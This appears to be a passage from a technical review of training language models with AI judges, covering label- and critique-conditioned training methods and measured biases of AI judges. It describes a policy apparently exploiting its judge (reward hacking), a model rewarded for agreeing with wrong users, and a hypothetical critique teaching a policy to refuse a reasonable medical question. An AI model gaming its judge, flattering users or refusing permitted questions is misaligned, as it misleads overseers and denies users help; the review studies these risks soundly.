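Castillo and colleagues instead built a 3-billion-parameter model that receives its labels through a separate network, which the conversation can't affect. They could steer it more strongly than a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B steered with prompts, and it withstood adversarial prompts that defeated the Pythia model. They did not test a model trained with ALT, which might resist such prompts better than the Pythia model, since that model never learned to follow labels. Their solution also requires training the model from scratch, so it would give up much of ALT's simplicity.

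#### Labels that describe the judge

A label can also describe the judge instead of the reply, which might reduce the harm from the judge's known errors. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) include a description of the evaluator in each training prompt, then ask the policy for a reply that would satisfy a better evaluator than any it trained with. In ALT, the label might describe a judge that mistakes refusals for helpful replies, and the target feedback would describe a judge that doesn't make this error.

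They tried this in two small experiments. In the first, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant. When they asked the model for an unbiased article, an AI evaluator rated 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% after the same training without labels. Labels assigned at random gave 49.4%, so the extra text alone did not help. However, the original model scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels made up less than half of the drop caused by the slanted articles.

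In the second experiment, a model checked simple sums and got a reward for agreeing with the user, even when the user was wrong. Each label gave the strength of this incentive, and the researchers then asked for replies to an evaluator with no such bias. The model accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% without labels. Results varied widely between training runs because the model did not learn to use the label in three of the nine.

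Harris and colleagues knew exactly how their evaluators were biased because they had designed the bias. A developer who uses a language model as a judge would first have to find and measure its errors.

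## Learning from free-form written critiques

In the ALT dialogue experiment, the judge could choose from only four verdicts. A written critique can include much more detail, for example that a reply is accurate but leaves the answer until the last paragraph, so a policy might learn more from it. Critiques help a lot on logic puzzles, where the final answer can be checked separately, but on ordinary chat the gains look smaller and less certain. The main test on chat measured helpfulness but not harmlessness.

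### What a single number leaves out

Luo and colleagues give three arguments against reducing a judgement to one number. First, very different replies can get the same score. A judge might give 0.8 both to a reply that is correct but repetitive and to one that is compact but full of typos. The score doesn't show which part of either reply the policy should keep. Second, some feedback has no obvious score, such as a user's comment "I'm not sure, maybe try again?" Third, scores from different tasks are hard to compare, because praise is much easier to earn on a simple sum than on a difficult program.

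Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, point out that a pass-or-fail mark carries at most one bit of information, however long the answer is. If a policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, it needs roughly 1,000 attempts to learn anything from the reward. A critique of the first attempt can already explain what went wrong.

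This argument is weaker against a judge's scores than against a pass-or-fail check. The average score used in direct RLAIF varies continuously, and a developer can ask for separate scores for accuracy, clarity and safety. Extra information also helps only if it is true and the policy can use it. Comments that vary at random, for example, contain a lot of information in the technical sense but give the policy nothing useful to learn.

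### ALT with written feedback

Abadal Lloret and colleagues tried replacing ALT's fixed labels with free-form feedback on summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-3.5-Turbo first analyzed each summary's coherence, accuracy and coverage, then wrote a comment of at most ten words and gave a score from 0 to 3. The researchers trained the policy, a 6-billion-parameter model, with the comment in front of the prompt. They left the score out of the prompt but still used it to balance good and bad summaries in the training data and to find comments that could serve as target feedback.

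Learning from written critiques failed to improve the summaries. After six rounds, the policy's summaries differed noticeably from the SFT model's, but GPT-4 preferred them only 51% of the time. They won 33% of comparisons with PPO's summaries. The separate reward model scored them 2.82, slightly below the SFT model's 2.89.

The researchers blame unreliable feedback, because they saw GPT-3.5-Turbo give contradictory comments on the same summary. It gave more consistent feedback when it had to choose from a fixed list. If it calls a summary "accurate" once and "inaccurate" another time, the policy can't learn what either word means.

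Another problem is that most of the published comments seem to add little information to the score. Those on top-scoring summaries mainly rearrange the words "accurate", "concise", "coherent" and "good coverage". Only a few mention anything specific to the post, such as missing details about a trip. From a limited number of examples, the policy had to learn that dozens of different sentences mean almost the same thing, which is harder than learning five labels.

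The failure on summaries is weak evidence against written critiques in general. GPT-3.5-Turbo was a poor judge by current standards, and ten words leave little room for explanation. The study also never had GPT-3.5-Turbo choose fixed labels for summaries. Its fixed labels worked on dialogue, but that was a different task with a different policy, so the failure could come from the judge, the format or both.

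### The feedback-conditional policy

Luo and colleagues had more success with a similar method and a newer judge, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. They call the result a feedback-conditional policy. As in ALT, a critique goes in front of the prompt and the policy learns to write the answer that earned it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on mathematics problems:

1. The model writes eight answers to each problem. The researchers drop any problem where all the answers are right or all are wrong, and keep one right and one wrong answer to each of the others.
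2. GPT-5-nano writes a critique of each answer and a score from 0 to 10.
3. The policy trains on all these answers, good and bad, with their critiques in front. This is the offline stage.
4. In the online stage, the researchers put a randomly chosen positive critique in front of each new problem and the policy writes four answers.
5. GPT-5-nano writes a fresh critique of each answer, and the policy trains on the answer with this new critique in front.

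Like ALT's new verdicts in each round, the fresh critique corrects the policy's idea of what praise means.

The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and three general-reasoning benchmarks, for which the researchers trained a separate policy. Rejection sampling means SFT on correct answers only.

| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
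| Rejection sampling | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Critiques, offline only | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Rejection sampling, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Critiques, offline then online | 38.7% | 47.8% |

On mathematics, GRPO learned from scores that GPT-5-nano gave using the same prompt, so this is close to a direct comparison between written critiques and numerical scores. The two performed about equally, since a 0.3-point lead means little when a change in batch size moved the mathematics average by 3.4 points.

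The critiques may have added so little because the judge's instructions kept them vague. GPT-5-nano had to describe the answer using only adjectives and adverbs, and was not allowed to mention where it went wrong. A typical critique calls an answer correct and clear but slightly verbose. This is closer to a set of labels than to detailed feedback, so the experiment doesn't show what a detailed critique could do.

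Luo and colleagues' method uses no reward in the update, but they used scores to decide which critiques counted as positive and a correctness check to select the answers for the offline stage. They describe the method as working without scalar rewards or data filtering, which is therefore only partly true. The judge also had the reference answer in its prompt, and most dialogue has no reference answer.

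#### What the critique controls

The policy learned what the critiques meant. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, it answered 68.5% correctly after a fully positive critique and 17.1% after a fully negative one. The starting model scored 63.8%, so training on bad answers did not stop the policy from writing good ones. After a critique that mentioned superfluous code, 74% of answers contained code, compared with 23% after the positive critique. The same critiques had almost no effect on the ordinary instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, which scored between 76% and 78% regardless of the critique.

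The researchers also tested feedback in the style of a casual user, such as a remark that the solution looks right but is really long. Switching to this style lowered the mathematics average from 35.3% to 32.8%. Both runs used a less effective training schedule than the one that reached 38.7%. Casual feedback still improved on the starting model by 5.8 points, which is encouraging because users give such feedback for free. But GPT-5-nano wrote the casual remarks with the reference answer in its prompt, so they were probably more reliable than remarks from real users.

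Praise for concision caused a more serious problem. Some positive critiques called an answer concise, so using them as target feedback produced shorter answers. The judge then praised those answers for being concise and the policy trained on them, so average length kept falling and training became unstable. The praise was accurate each time, so a more accurate judge would not have prevented this. When the researchers removed critiques about length from the target feedback, answers grew steadily longer, as they usually do when reinforcement learning improves a model's mathematics.

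The policy trained on written critiques was as accurate as the policy trained with GRPO on numerical scores, although the judge, GPT-5-nano, gave the GRPO policy's answers higher scores later in training. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that GRPO had begun to exploit the judge and that their method had not. That is plausible, since GRPO's higher scores brought no extra accuracy. However, the critique-trained policy also learns to produce answers that the judge rates favourably, and we can't conclude from one comparison on mathematics that it would resist reward hacking in dialogue.

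### Turning critiques into better first attempts

A feedback-conditional policy needs a favourable critique in front of every user's message. Song and colleagues wanted a policy that uses critiques in training but needs none once deployed. One way is to have the policy answer, read a critique and answer again, and to reward both attempts, but this may only teach it to use critiques. On Knights and Knaves, a set of puzzles about who is lying, a policy trained this way solved 35% on the first attempt, compared with 37% for ordinary GRPO. First attempts improved greatly on only one of the three puzzle types.

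#### Self-distillation

Their first solution trains the policy to write its revised answer straight away:

1. The policy writes a first answer, $y_0$, to the prompt $x$.
2. The judge writes a critique.
3. The policy reads the prompt, its answer and the critique, and writes a revised answer, $y_1$.
4. A correctness check or a judge gives both answers a numerical reward, $R$.
5. Training changes the probability of $y_1$ given the original prompt alone, as if the policy had never seen the critique.

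For revision $i$ out of $N$, the update follows

$$A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1^i\mid x),\qquad A_i=R(x,y_1^i)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}R(x,y_0^j).$$

The policy becomes more likely to write a revision that beats the average *first* attempt. Suppose one of four first attempts is right, and all four revisions are. Each revision then gets an advantage of $1-0.25=0.75$. GRPO would normally compare the revisions with one another and give them all zero, so the policy would learn nothing when the critiques had worked best. This would happen often, since about two-thirds of groups of eight will contain no failures if 95% of revisions are right.

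The policy wrote $y_1$ after reading the critique, so an exact calculation would multiply each update by the probability of $y_1$ without the critique, divided by its probability with it. The method deliberately omits this ratio, which varies enormously over a long answer. Song and colleagues found that omitting it biases the updates but makes training more stable and the final policy better.

#### Feedback modelling

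Their other method trains the policy to predict the judge's critique. After each answer, the policy gets an extra SFT-style loss on the critique $c$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{critique}}=-\log\pi_\theta(c\mid x,y),$$

alongside the usual reinforcement learning on numerical rewards. This does not directly teach the policy to write a better answer. Song and colleagues argue that it helps because predicting critiques requires the policy to represent what is wrong with an answer, which a rare reward would teach much more slowly.

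Training a model to predict critiques seems to help alongside a reward but not in place of one. When Luo and colleagues trained a model only to write critiques, using vague examples from GPT-5-nano, its average mathematics score fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. A policy trained on both critiques and a reward can also critique and revise its own answers when people use it. In Song and colleagues' tests, revising this way improved the answers further, but the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

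#### Results on puzzles, mathematics and writing

The policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the critiques came from Qwen3-235B, a model about 30 times larger. All scores below are for first attempts, made without a critique.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path puzzles | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
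| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench, story writing (out of 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench, varied writing (out of 10) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains are large on puzzles that the model could rarely solve at first and small on mathematics. Critiques seem most useful when success is too rare for the model to learn much from the reward. In one case described in the paper, a critique stopped the policy from declaring every problem impossible. AI judges assigned the writing scores.

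Song and colleagues also replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the policy's answer was correct. Self-distillation then did clearly worse on both Knights and Knaves and mathematics. Since the rest of the method stayed the same, this is good evidence that the content of a critique can teach the policy more than a correctness label can.

The imitation objection applies here too, because a critique from a much larger judge can contain hints about the solution. The main comparison doesn't include a policy trained to imitate Qwen3-235B's answers.

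### Reassessing each token with hindsight

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, go further and skip the revised answer. Their method, SDPO, uses feedback to work out which parts of the original answer were wrong:

1. The policy writes several answers to a programming problem.
2. Tests run each program and return text, such as an error message with a line number.
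3. The same model gets the problem and this feedback, and recomputes the probability of every token in the original answer. The researchers call the model in this role the self-teacher.
4. Training moves the policy's probabilities towards the self-teacher's at each position.

A token $\hat y_t$ at position $t$ is reinforced according to

$$A_t(\hat y_t)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\hat y_t\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(\hat y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

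where $f$ is the feedback and $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point. If the feedback lowers a token's probability from 40% to 10%, its value is $\log(0.1/0.4)$, or about −1.4. If the feedback makes no difference, the value is zero.

In the paper's example, a user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to $n$. The model writes one, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The self-teacher changes its probabilities mainly at the few tokens that set the end of the range. GRPO would have penalised every token in the answer equally. The calculation takes little compute because the model processes an existing answer instead of writing a new one.

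SDPO's loss contains no numerical reward, but the method still requires information about which programs passed. When one of the policy's other attempts at the same problem succeeds, SDPO also gives that solution to the self-teacher.

#### Results on code

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, using some of the tests for training and the full set for evaluation. The model's accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers.

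Error messages account for only part of this gain. In shorter runs, SDPO reached 39.9% with error messages alone, which was about as good as GRPO, 42.6% with the policy's own successful solutions alone, and 48.3% with both. On science questions and tool use, where there was no text feedback, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, because the self-teacher can use a successful attempt to identify where a failed one went wrong.

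SDPO also needs a model that can make good use of feedback. Its advantage over GRPO was large for Qwen3-8B and small for the smallest Qwen3 models, and SDPO did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. These results suggest that SDPO may work poorly for policies the size of Pythia-2.8B. The self-teacher has to change slowly, if at all. When it changed with every update, accuracy never exceeded 36.1% and training eventually broke down. A frozen self-teacher reached 48.8% and a slowly updated one about 50%. Zhu and colleagues found a similar benefit from freezing the judge in their experiments on self-rewarding models.

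These experiments did not train on dialogue, and they used test output, which is far more reliable than a judge's critique. Training on code with SDPO made the model worse at chat, though less so than training with GRPO. The model's win rate on the hard prompts of ArenaHard-v2 fell from 14.0% to 12.3% with SDPO and to 12.0% with GRPO.

### Tests on conversation

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, tested critiques on ordinary chat. They trained two 8-billion-parameter policies on 7,500 real user prompts, with Qwen3-235B as the judge. Their method, GOLF, works as follows:

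1. The policy writes a group of replies to a prompt.
2. The judge compares each reply with one written by GPT-4o. A reply gets a reward of 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses, along with a critique.
3. The policy sees all the losing replies and their critiques together, and writes a set of improved replies.
4. If every reply in the original group lost, one improved reply that won replaces one of them.
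5. The policy trains with a version of GRPO on the resulting group, and separately on the task of improving replies.

Step 4 handles groups that would otherwise provide no training signal. Like self-distillation, it trains the policy to write the improved reply from the prompt alone.

The table shows average scores across five benchmarks of chat, instruction following and creative writing, all judged by GPT-4o. Critique-GRPO is an earlier method in which the policy revises one reply at a time using that reply's critique.

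| Training signal | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 54.0 |
| Judge's score from 1 to 10 | 35.8 | 63.0 |
| Judge's comparison with GPT-4o's reply | 39.9 | 67.0 |
| Same comparison, plus single critiques (Critique-GRPO) | 40.9 | 67.0 |
| Same comparison, plus grouped critiques (GOLF) | 50.2 | 69.3 |

Adding single critiques to the comparison reward raised Llama's score by one point but did not improve Qwen's. Critiques helped more when the policy's input also included its other failed replies. Removing the critiques from GOLF lowered its average by 18.9%, and removing the other replies lowered it by 12.2%, so both seem to contribute.

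The large gain for Llama calls for some caution because much of it comes from one measure, a length-adjusted win rate on which GOLF scored 69.7% and Critique-GRPO 43.3%. The 69.7% looks odd because GOLF's unadjusted win rate on the same benchmark was 53.4%, while the two figures are within about six points of each other for every other policy in the table. Without the length-adjusted measure, GOLF's lead over Critique-GRPO on Llama falls from 9.3 points to 5.9. Its lead on Qwen is 2.3 points with the measure included.

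The same model, GPT-4o, wrote the reference replies for the training reward and graded the final policies. The published comparison uses no human raters and doesn't measure harmlessness.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained on longer conversations in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*. Their model, DITTO, imitates people, such as a user with a particular personality or a character in a novel. The policy writes a reply or plays out a conversation, receives a judge's critique and tries again. GRPO then compares the first and second attempts in one group. DITTO averaged 0.726 over ten tasks, compared with 0.678 for GRPO. In conversations where two characters pursue private goals, DITTO scored 0.470 and GRPO 0.423, and DITTO was better at keeping its character's secrets. It did slightly worse than GRPO on role-play from novels. Critiques can therefore help in conversations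 of many turns, although imitating people accurately, including rude ones, is a different goal from being a helpful and harmless assistant.

| Method | Source of the text | Tested on | Use of numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALT with comments | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Summaries | Scores balance the data and pick target feedback |
| Feedback-conditional policy | GPT-5-nano | Mathematics, general reasoning | Scores pick the target feedback |
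| Song and colleagues' two methods | Qwen3-235B | Puzzles, mathematics, writing | Reward throughout |
| SDPO | Program tests | Code | Tests pick out successful attempts |
| GOLF | Qwen3-235B on chat | Chat and writing; also mathematics, code and instructions | Reward throughout |
| DITTO | A language model | Simulating people | Reward throughout |

None of these results is about training an assistant to be both helpful and harmless. Constitutional AI used written critiques for harmlessness, but they made no noticeable difference in its largest models. A fair test would be to train three policies on the HH prompts with the same judge, giving one the judge's scores, one its verdicts and one its full critiques, and then ask people to compare the replies.

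### When the critique is wrong

A policy that learns from critiques may also learn from bad ones. Suppose a user asks whether two common painkillers are safe to take together. The policy answers correctly, but the judge writes that it should have declined to give medical advice, so the policy revises its reply into a refusal. If training rewards the revision, the policy learns to refuse a reasonable question, and learns faster than it would from a low score because the critique specified the change.

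The damage from a wrong critique depends on the method. In self-distillation with an independent reward, a wrong critique wastes an attempt, but the harm is limited because the correctness check stops the policy from learning the error. For example, if half the first attempts at a mathematics problem are right and a misleading critique produces a wrong revision, that revision gets $0-0.5=-0.5$ and becomes less likely.

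Dialogue has no such check. In GOLF's chat experiment, Qwen3-235B both wrote the critiques and judged which replies won. If it wrongly treats a warning as a requirement for a good reply, its critique may recommend adding one, and it may then reward the revision that does. The reward can still detect when the policy revises a reply badly, but not when Qwen3-235B makes the same mistake in both the critique and the judgment.

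SDPO has even less protection against false feedback, because its loss includes no reward to counteract it. Training moves the policy towards the self-teacher's predictions, which are conditioned on the feedback. A self-teacher that can recognise a false critique might ignore it, but otherwise the error would pass to the policy. Accurate feedback can also mislead because, as Tayal and colleagues note, a model may attribute an error message to the wrong cause. Hübotter and colleagues found that mixing in GRPO's reward made SDPO work better on Qwen3-0.6B, their smallest model, and slightly worse on stronger ones. This suggests that a numerical reward is a useful safeguard when the self-teacher is unreliable.

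In a feedback-conditional policy, random mistakes in the feedback mostly weaken the link between praise and quality. Consistent mistakes are worse because repeated rounds can amplify them, as in ALT. Luo and colleagues say their method needs only feedback that is not deceptive, but their judge had the reference answers. Huang and colleagues also gave their judge the correct answers when it wrote critiques for mathematics. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about critiques from a judge that is confidently wrong. Song and colleagues expect real feedback to need filtering because it may be noisy or subjective.

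A developer can reduce the risk fairly easily. One judge can write the critiques and an unrelated one can supply the reward, so that a mistake gets through only if both miss it. Before training, people can also compare a few hundred first attempts with their revisions. If they don't prefer the revisions, training the policy to produce them directly will not help.

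## Measured biases and inconsistencies of AI judges

The harm from a wrong verdict or critique depends on whether the judge makes the same mistake every time. Researchers can test this before training by giving a judge fixed replies and changing something that should not matter, such as their order, formatting or supposed author. Strong recent judges pass many tests that older ones failed, but most still prefer headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content. They are also often unreliable on harmlessness, because apologies influence their verdicts and they disagree about what counts as safe.

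### Random error and bias

Suppose a judge gives a reply the score

$$s=q+b\,z+\varepsilon,$$

where $q$ is the reply's real quality, $z$ is a feature that has nothing to do with quality, $b$ is the weight the judge gives that feature, and $\varepsilon$ is a random error with an average of zero and a variance of $\sigma^2$. Averaging $n$ scores cuts the variance of the random part to $\sigma^2/n$, but the bias $bz$ stays the same however many scores go into the average.

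Training combines many thousands of judgements, so random errors mostly slow it down. If a judge picks the wrong reply in a random 20% of comparisons, the better reply still wins 80% to 20%, and training gets 60% of the signal that a perfect judge would give. But a bias pushes the policy in the same direction on every prompt. If the judge adds $b$ to the score of any reply with a certain feature, a policy that learns to add that feature earns $b$ more each time.

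### People as a baseline

In the earlier checks, people agreed with each other on only 73–77% of summaries and about 63% of dialogue, so an AI judge can't be expected to agree with them much more often.

Raw agreement can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two judges each call 95% of replies safe. They would agree 90.5% of the time even if they applied the labels at random, so an agreement of 92% means very little. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

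$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Here it is only $0.015/0.095$, or about 0.16, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People also vary a lot by this measure. In *PowerBench* (2026), where annotators graded replies on points such as whether they refused a request, each annotator's kappa against the majority of the others ranged from 0.57 to 0.93. The AI judge agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

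Agreement figures don't reflect one advantage of using many human labellers, which is that their individual quirks partly cancel out. A single AI judge applies its own quirks to every reply. Preferences that most people share, such as a taste for long summaries, don't cancel out in either case.

### Twelve biases in one benchmark

Reward models have biases too, so a fair comparison must include them. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested language-model judges and reward models on the same data. They took pairs of replies that people had compared and changed each pair so that an irrelevant feature favoured the worse reply. For example, they had a language model rewrite the worse reply to sound more confident, or they added a statement to the prompt that 90% of people preferred it. For rewritten pairs, another model checked that the better reply was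 still better.

The table gives the share of correct verdicts that became wrong after the change. The overall figure covers all twelve biases for prompted judges and nine for reward models, which score each reply alone and so can't favour one for its position.

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Agreeing with the user | Majority opinion | Order | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 39.7% | 43.6% | 52.8% | 35.2% |
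| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 22.4% | 26.9% | 21.7% | 45.8% | 22.2% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 14.8% | 8.8% | 9.1% | 12.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 9.2% | 15.1% | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 8.1% | 19.5% | 9.6% | 10.2% |
| Reward model: Skywork-V2, 8B | 15.5% | 20.4% | 13.7% | – | – | 11.4% |
| Reward model: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM | 38.2% | 35.2% | 19.8% | – | – | 23.3% |

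GPT-3.5-Turbo, the judge in ALT's dialogue experiment, did far worse than the large recent models. The best small reward models were about as robust as the best prompted judges, and a prompted 8-billion-parameter model was about as biased as an ordinary reward model of the same size. Replacing a reward model with a judge therefore doesn't remove these biases unless the judge is strong. Four language models fine-tuned for judging did no better than Qwen3-8B, with overall rates from 23.9% to 42.4%.

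Accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. The two reward models in the table were both about 83% accurate on the original pairs, but the second changed its correct verdicts twice as often as the first.

These rates overstate the bias of the strongest judges, because an inconsistent but unbiased judge would also change some verdicts from right to wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy across all the tests fell by only about two points. GPT-3.5-Turbo was clearly biased, changing 1,087 verdicts from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right.

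When the better reply opened with a statement such as "I am black", up to 55% of reward models' correct verdicts changed, compared with 12.7–29.5% for the general-purpose prompted judges. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as racial bias, which may explain some of the effect. But an AI assistant that claims a race or gender is also saying something false and irrelevant, which is a fair reason to mark it down. Comparing replies that claim different identities would separate the two explanations better than comparing replies that claim an identity with replies that don't.

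### Order of presentation

Lee and colleagues showed their judges each pair of summaries in both orders and counted how often a judge chose the same position twice, and so preferred a different summary each time. PaLM 2 L did this for 18% of pairs, PaLM 2 S for 21% and PaLM 2 XS for 56%. In these cases, PaLM 2 L nearly always picked the first summary shown, while the two smaller judges nearly always picked the second.

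Averaging a judge's preferences over both orders of the replies cancels a constant preference for a position, but doubles the number of calls. If a judge gives 80% to whichever reply comes first, each reply averages 50%, so the label favours neither. Such a label doesn't show which reply is better, so the smallest judge will have given weak guidance on many pairs. Scoring replies one at a time, as in direct RLAIF, avoids position bias.

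Recent models show more order bias when the two replies differ than when they are identical. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on pairs of identical replies and found almost no preference for either position, but this is an easy test because a judge can notice that the replies are the same and call a tie. In a safety test from 2025, GPT-4o showed no order bias on identical replies, but swapping the order of two different models' replies moved their win rates by 15 points. The order column in Zhou and colleagues' results, which also comes from pairs of different replies, shows a small problem for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini and a serious one for Qwen3-8B.

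The method used to combine verdicts from the two orders affects accuracy. Soumik recorded a tie whenever the verdicts conflicted. This slightly improved agreement with people on MT-Bench conversations, where people had often been undecided too. On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one reply is clearly better but the other looks more attractive, it lowered accuracy for all five judges, by up to 11 points, because it discarded correct verdicts. Averaging the judge's probabilities discards less information. If a judge gives a reply a 95% probability of being better in one order and 45% in the other, the average is 70%, which still favours that reply.

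### Length and formatting

A judge may be right to prefer long replies, since they often contain more content. Soumik separated length from content with two sets of pairs. In 50 pairs, one reply was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long but with no new facts. In 25 others, one reply was a complete answer and the other was the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. He also paired plain prose with the same content in markdown, the notation for headings, bold text and bullet points.

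The table gives the share of verdicts for the padded or formatted version minus the share against it, so zero means no preference.

| Judge | Padding | Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Three of the five judges rewarded padding. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured unpadded answers, although its score of −0.12 is a margin of only six verdicts out of 50. All five preferred the complete answer to the shortened one in 88–100% of pairs, so they can detect missing content. A blanket penalty on length would be a bad remedy because it would also penalise complete answers, and for a judge like Claude Sonnet 4 it would correct for a preference for padding that the judge didn't show.

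Human preferences for length also vary. In the Google study, correcting for length changed win rates much less for helpful dialogue than for summaries. For dialogue, the correction lowered RLAIF's win rate over SFT from 63% to 61% and RLHF's from 64% to 61%.

Every judge except Llama had a stronger preference for markdown than for padding, and most of the markdown preference does not seem to reflect what readers want. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Two annotators are too few to settle the human figure, but the gap between them and those four judges is wide. A policy can also learn formatting very easily, as happened with the model that ended up writing 81 bold headings per reply.

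Asking the judge to write out its reasoning before the verdict reduced the markdown preference from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of Soumik's remedies reduced every judge's preference for padding. He recommends removing differences in formatting before the judge sees the replies. This takes almost no effort, but a policy trained this way would get no feedback on whether its formatting helps the reader.

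### The judge's own replies and those of its relatives

Early studies found that AI judges prefer their own writing. Much of this apparent bias may be measurement error, because a strong model writes good replies and should rate them highly.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested self-preference with writing style removed. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 sentences, and repeated this 30 times. All ten then scored the choices from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made them. Seven gave their own choices a higher average score than the other models' choices. GPT-5.5, for example, gave its own an average of 5.78 and the others 4.92. But some judges were stricter than others, and nearly every judge scored some models' choices highly. After adjusting for both, and excluding two judges that gave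 almost everything the same score, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

The researchers then told the judges whose choices they were scoring, sometimes falsely. Choices labelled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9 and those labelled as another model's about 4.5, regardless of who had made them. A developer training a model on its own judgements can easily avoid this bias by not telling the model that the replies are its own.

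This experiment contained no prose, so it can't show whether judges favour prose in their own style. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) partly addresses that question using replies to mental-health conversations. Three judges from different companies seemed to favour or penalise replies from their own company's models, but the effect was indistinguishable from noise once the researchers corrected for how strict each judge was. The three judges also ranked the 20 models almost identically.

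#### Preference leakage

A judge may favour a policy trained on text written by the judge itself or by a related model. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a form of contamination. It arises when the judge and the model that wrote the training data are the same model, when one learned from the other, or when they belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

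The main experiment used three models as both writers and judges. Each wrote replies to the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set. Each judge then compared the students. Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$. The leakage score is

$$\mathrm{PLS}(i,j)=\frac12\left[\frac{W_{ii}-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-\bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right],$$

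where $\bar W_i$ is the average of $W_{ii}$ and $W_{ij}$, and $\bar W_j$ is the average of $W_{jj}$ and $W_{ji}$. If each judge gives its own student a win rate of 60% and the other judge gives that student only 40%, the score is 20%.

| Pair of writers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
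| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Leakage is therefore large for some pairs and near zero for others, such as GPT-4o and Llama. That result doesn't prove that either judge is fair, because the score measures only disagreement between the two and would also be zero if both liked the same habits. In further tests, leakage increased with the share of AI-written data in training and was highest in the smallest students. Li and colleagues suggest that small models learn mainly surface features such as format. That is a concern for dialogue policies the size of Pythia-2.8B.

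Preference leakage supports the earlier doubt about Sharma and colleagues' results, in which GPT-4 graded policies that had imitated GPT-4. A developer can avoid the most obvious cases by choosing a judge from a different family than the model that wrote the SFT examples. Indirect relationships are harder to rule out because most companies don't disclose what their models trained on.

### Different verdicts on the same reply

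AI judges also give different verdicts when the same comparison is repeated. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the comparison with the same instructions and at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. The outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of the prompts, but the overall score moved by only about one point because the errors largely cancelled out, as expected of random errors.

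Earlier judges changed their verdicts less often than GPT-4.1. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) found that 11 models changed between 0% and 5.7% of their safety verdicts when rerun at temperature zero. They explain that a busy server groups requests differently each time, which slightly changes the arithmetic. This can flip a verdict if the judge was nearly undecided, so many of these flips probably concern replies of about equal quality. GPT-4.1's higher rate may come partly from its written reasoning, since one different word early on can lead to a different conclusion.

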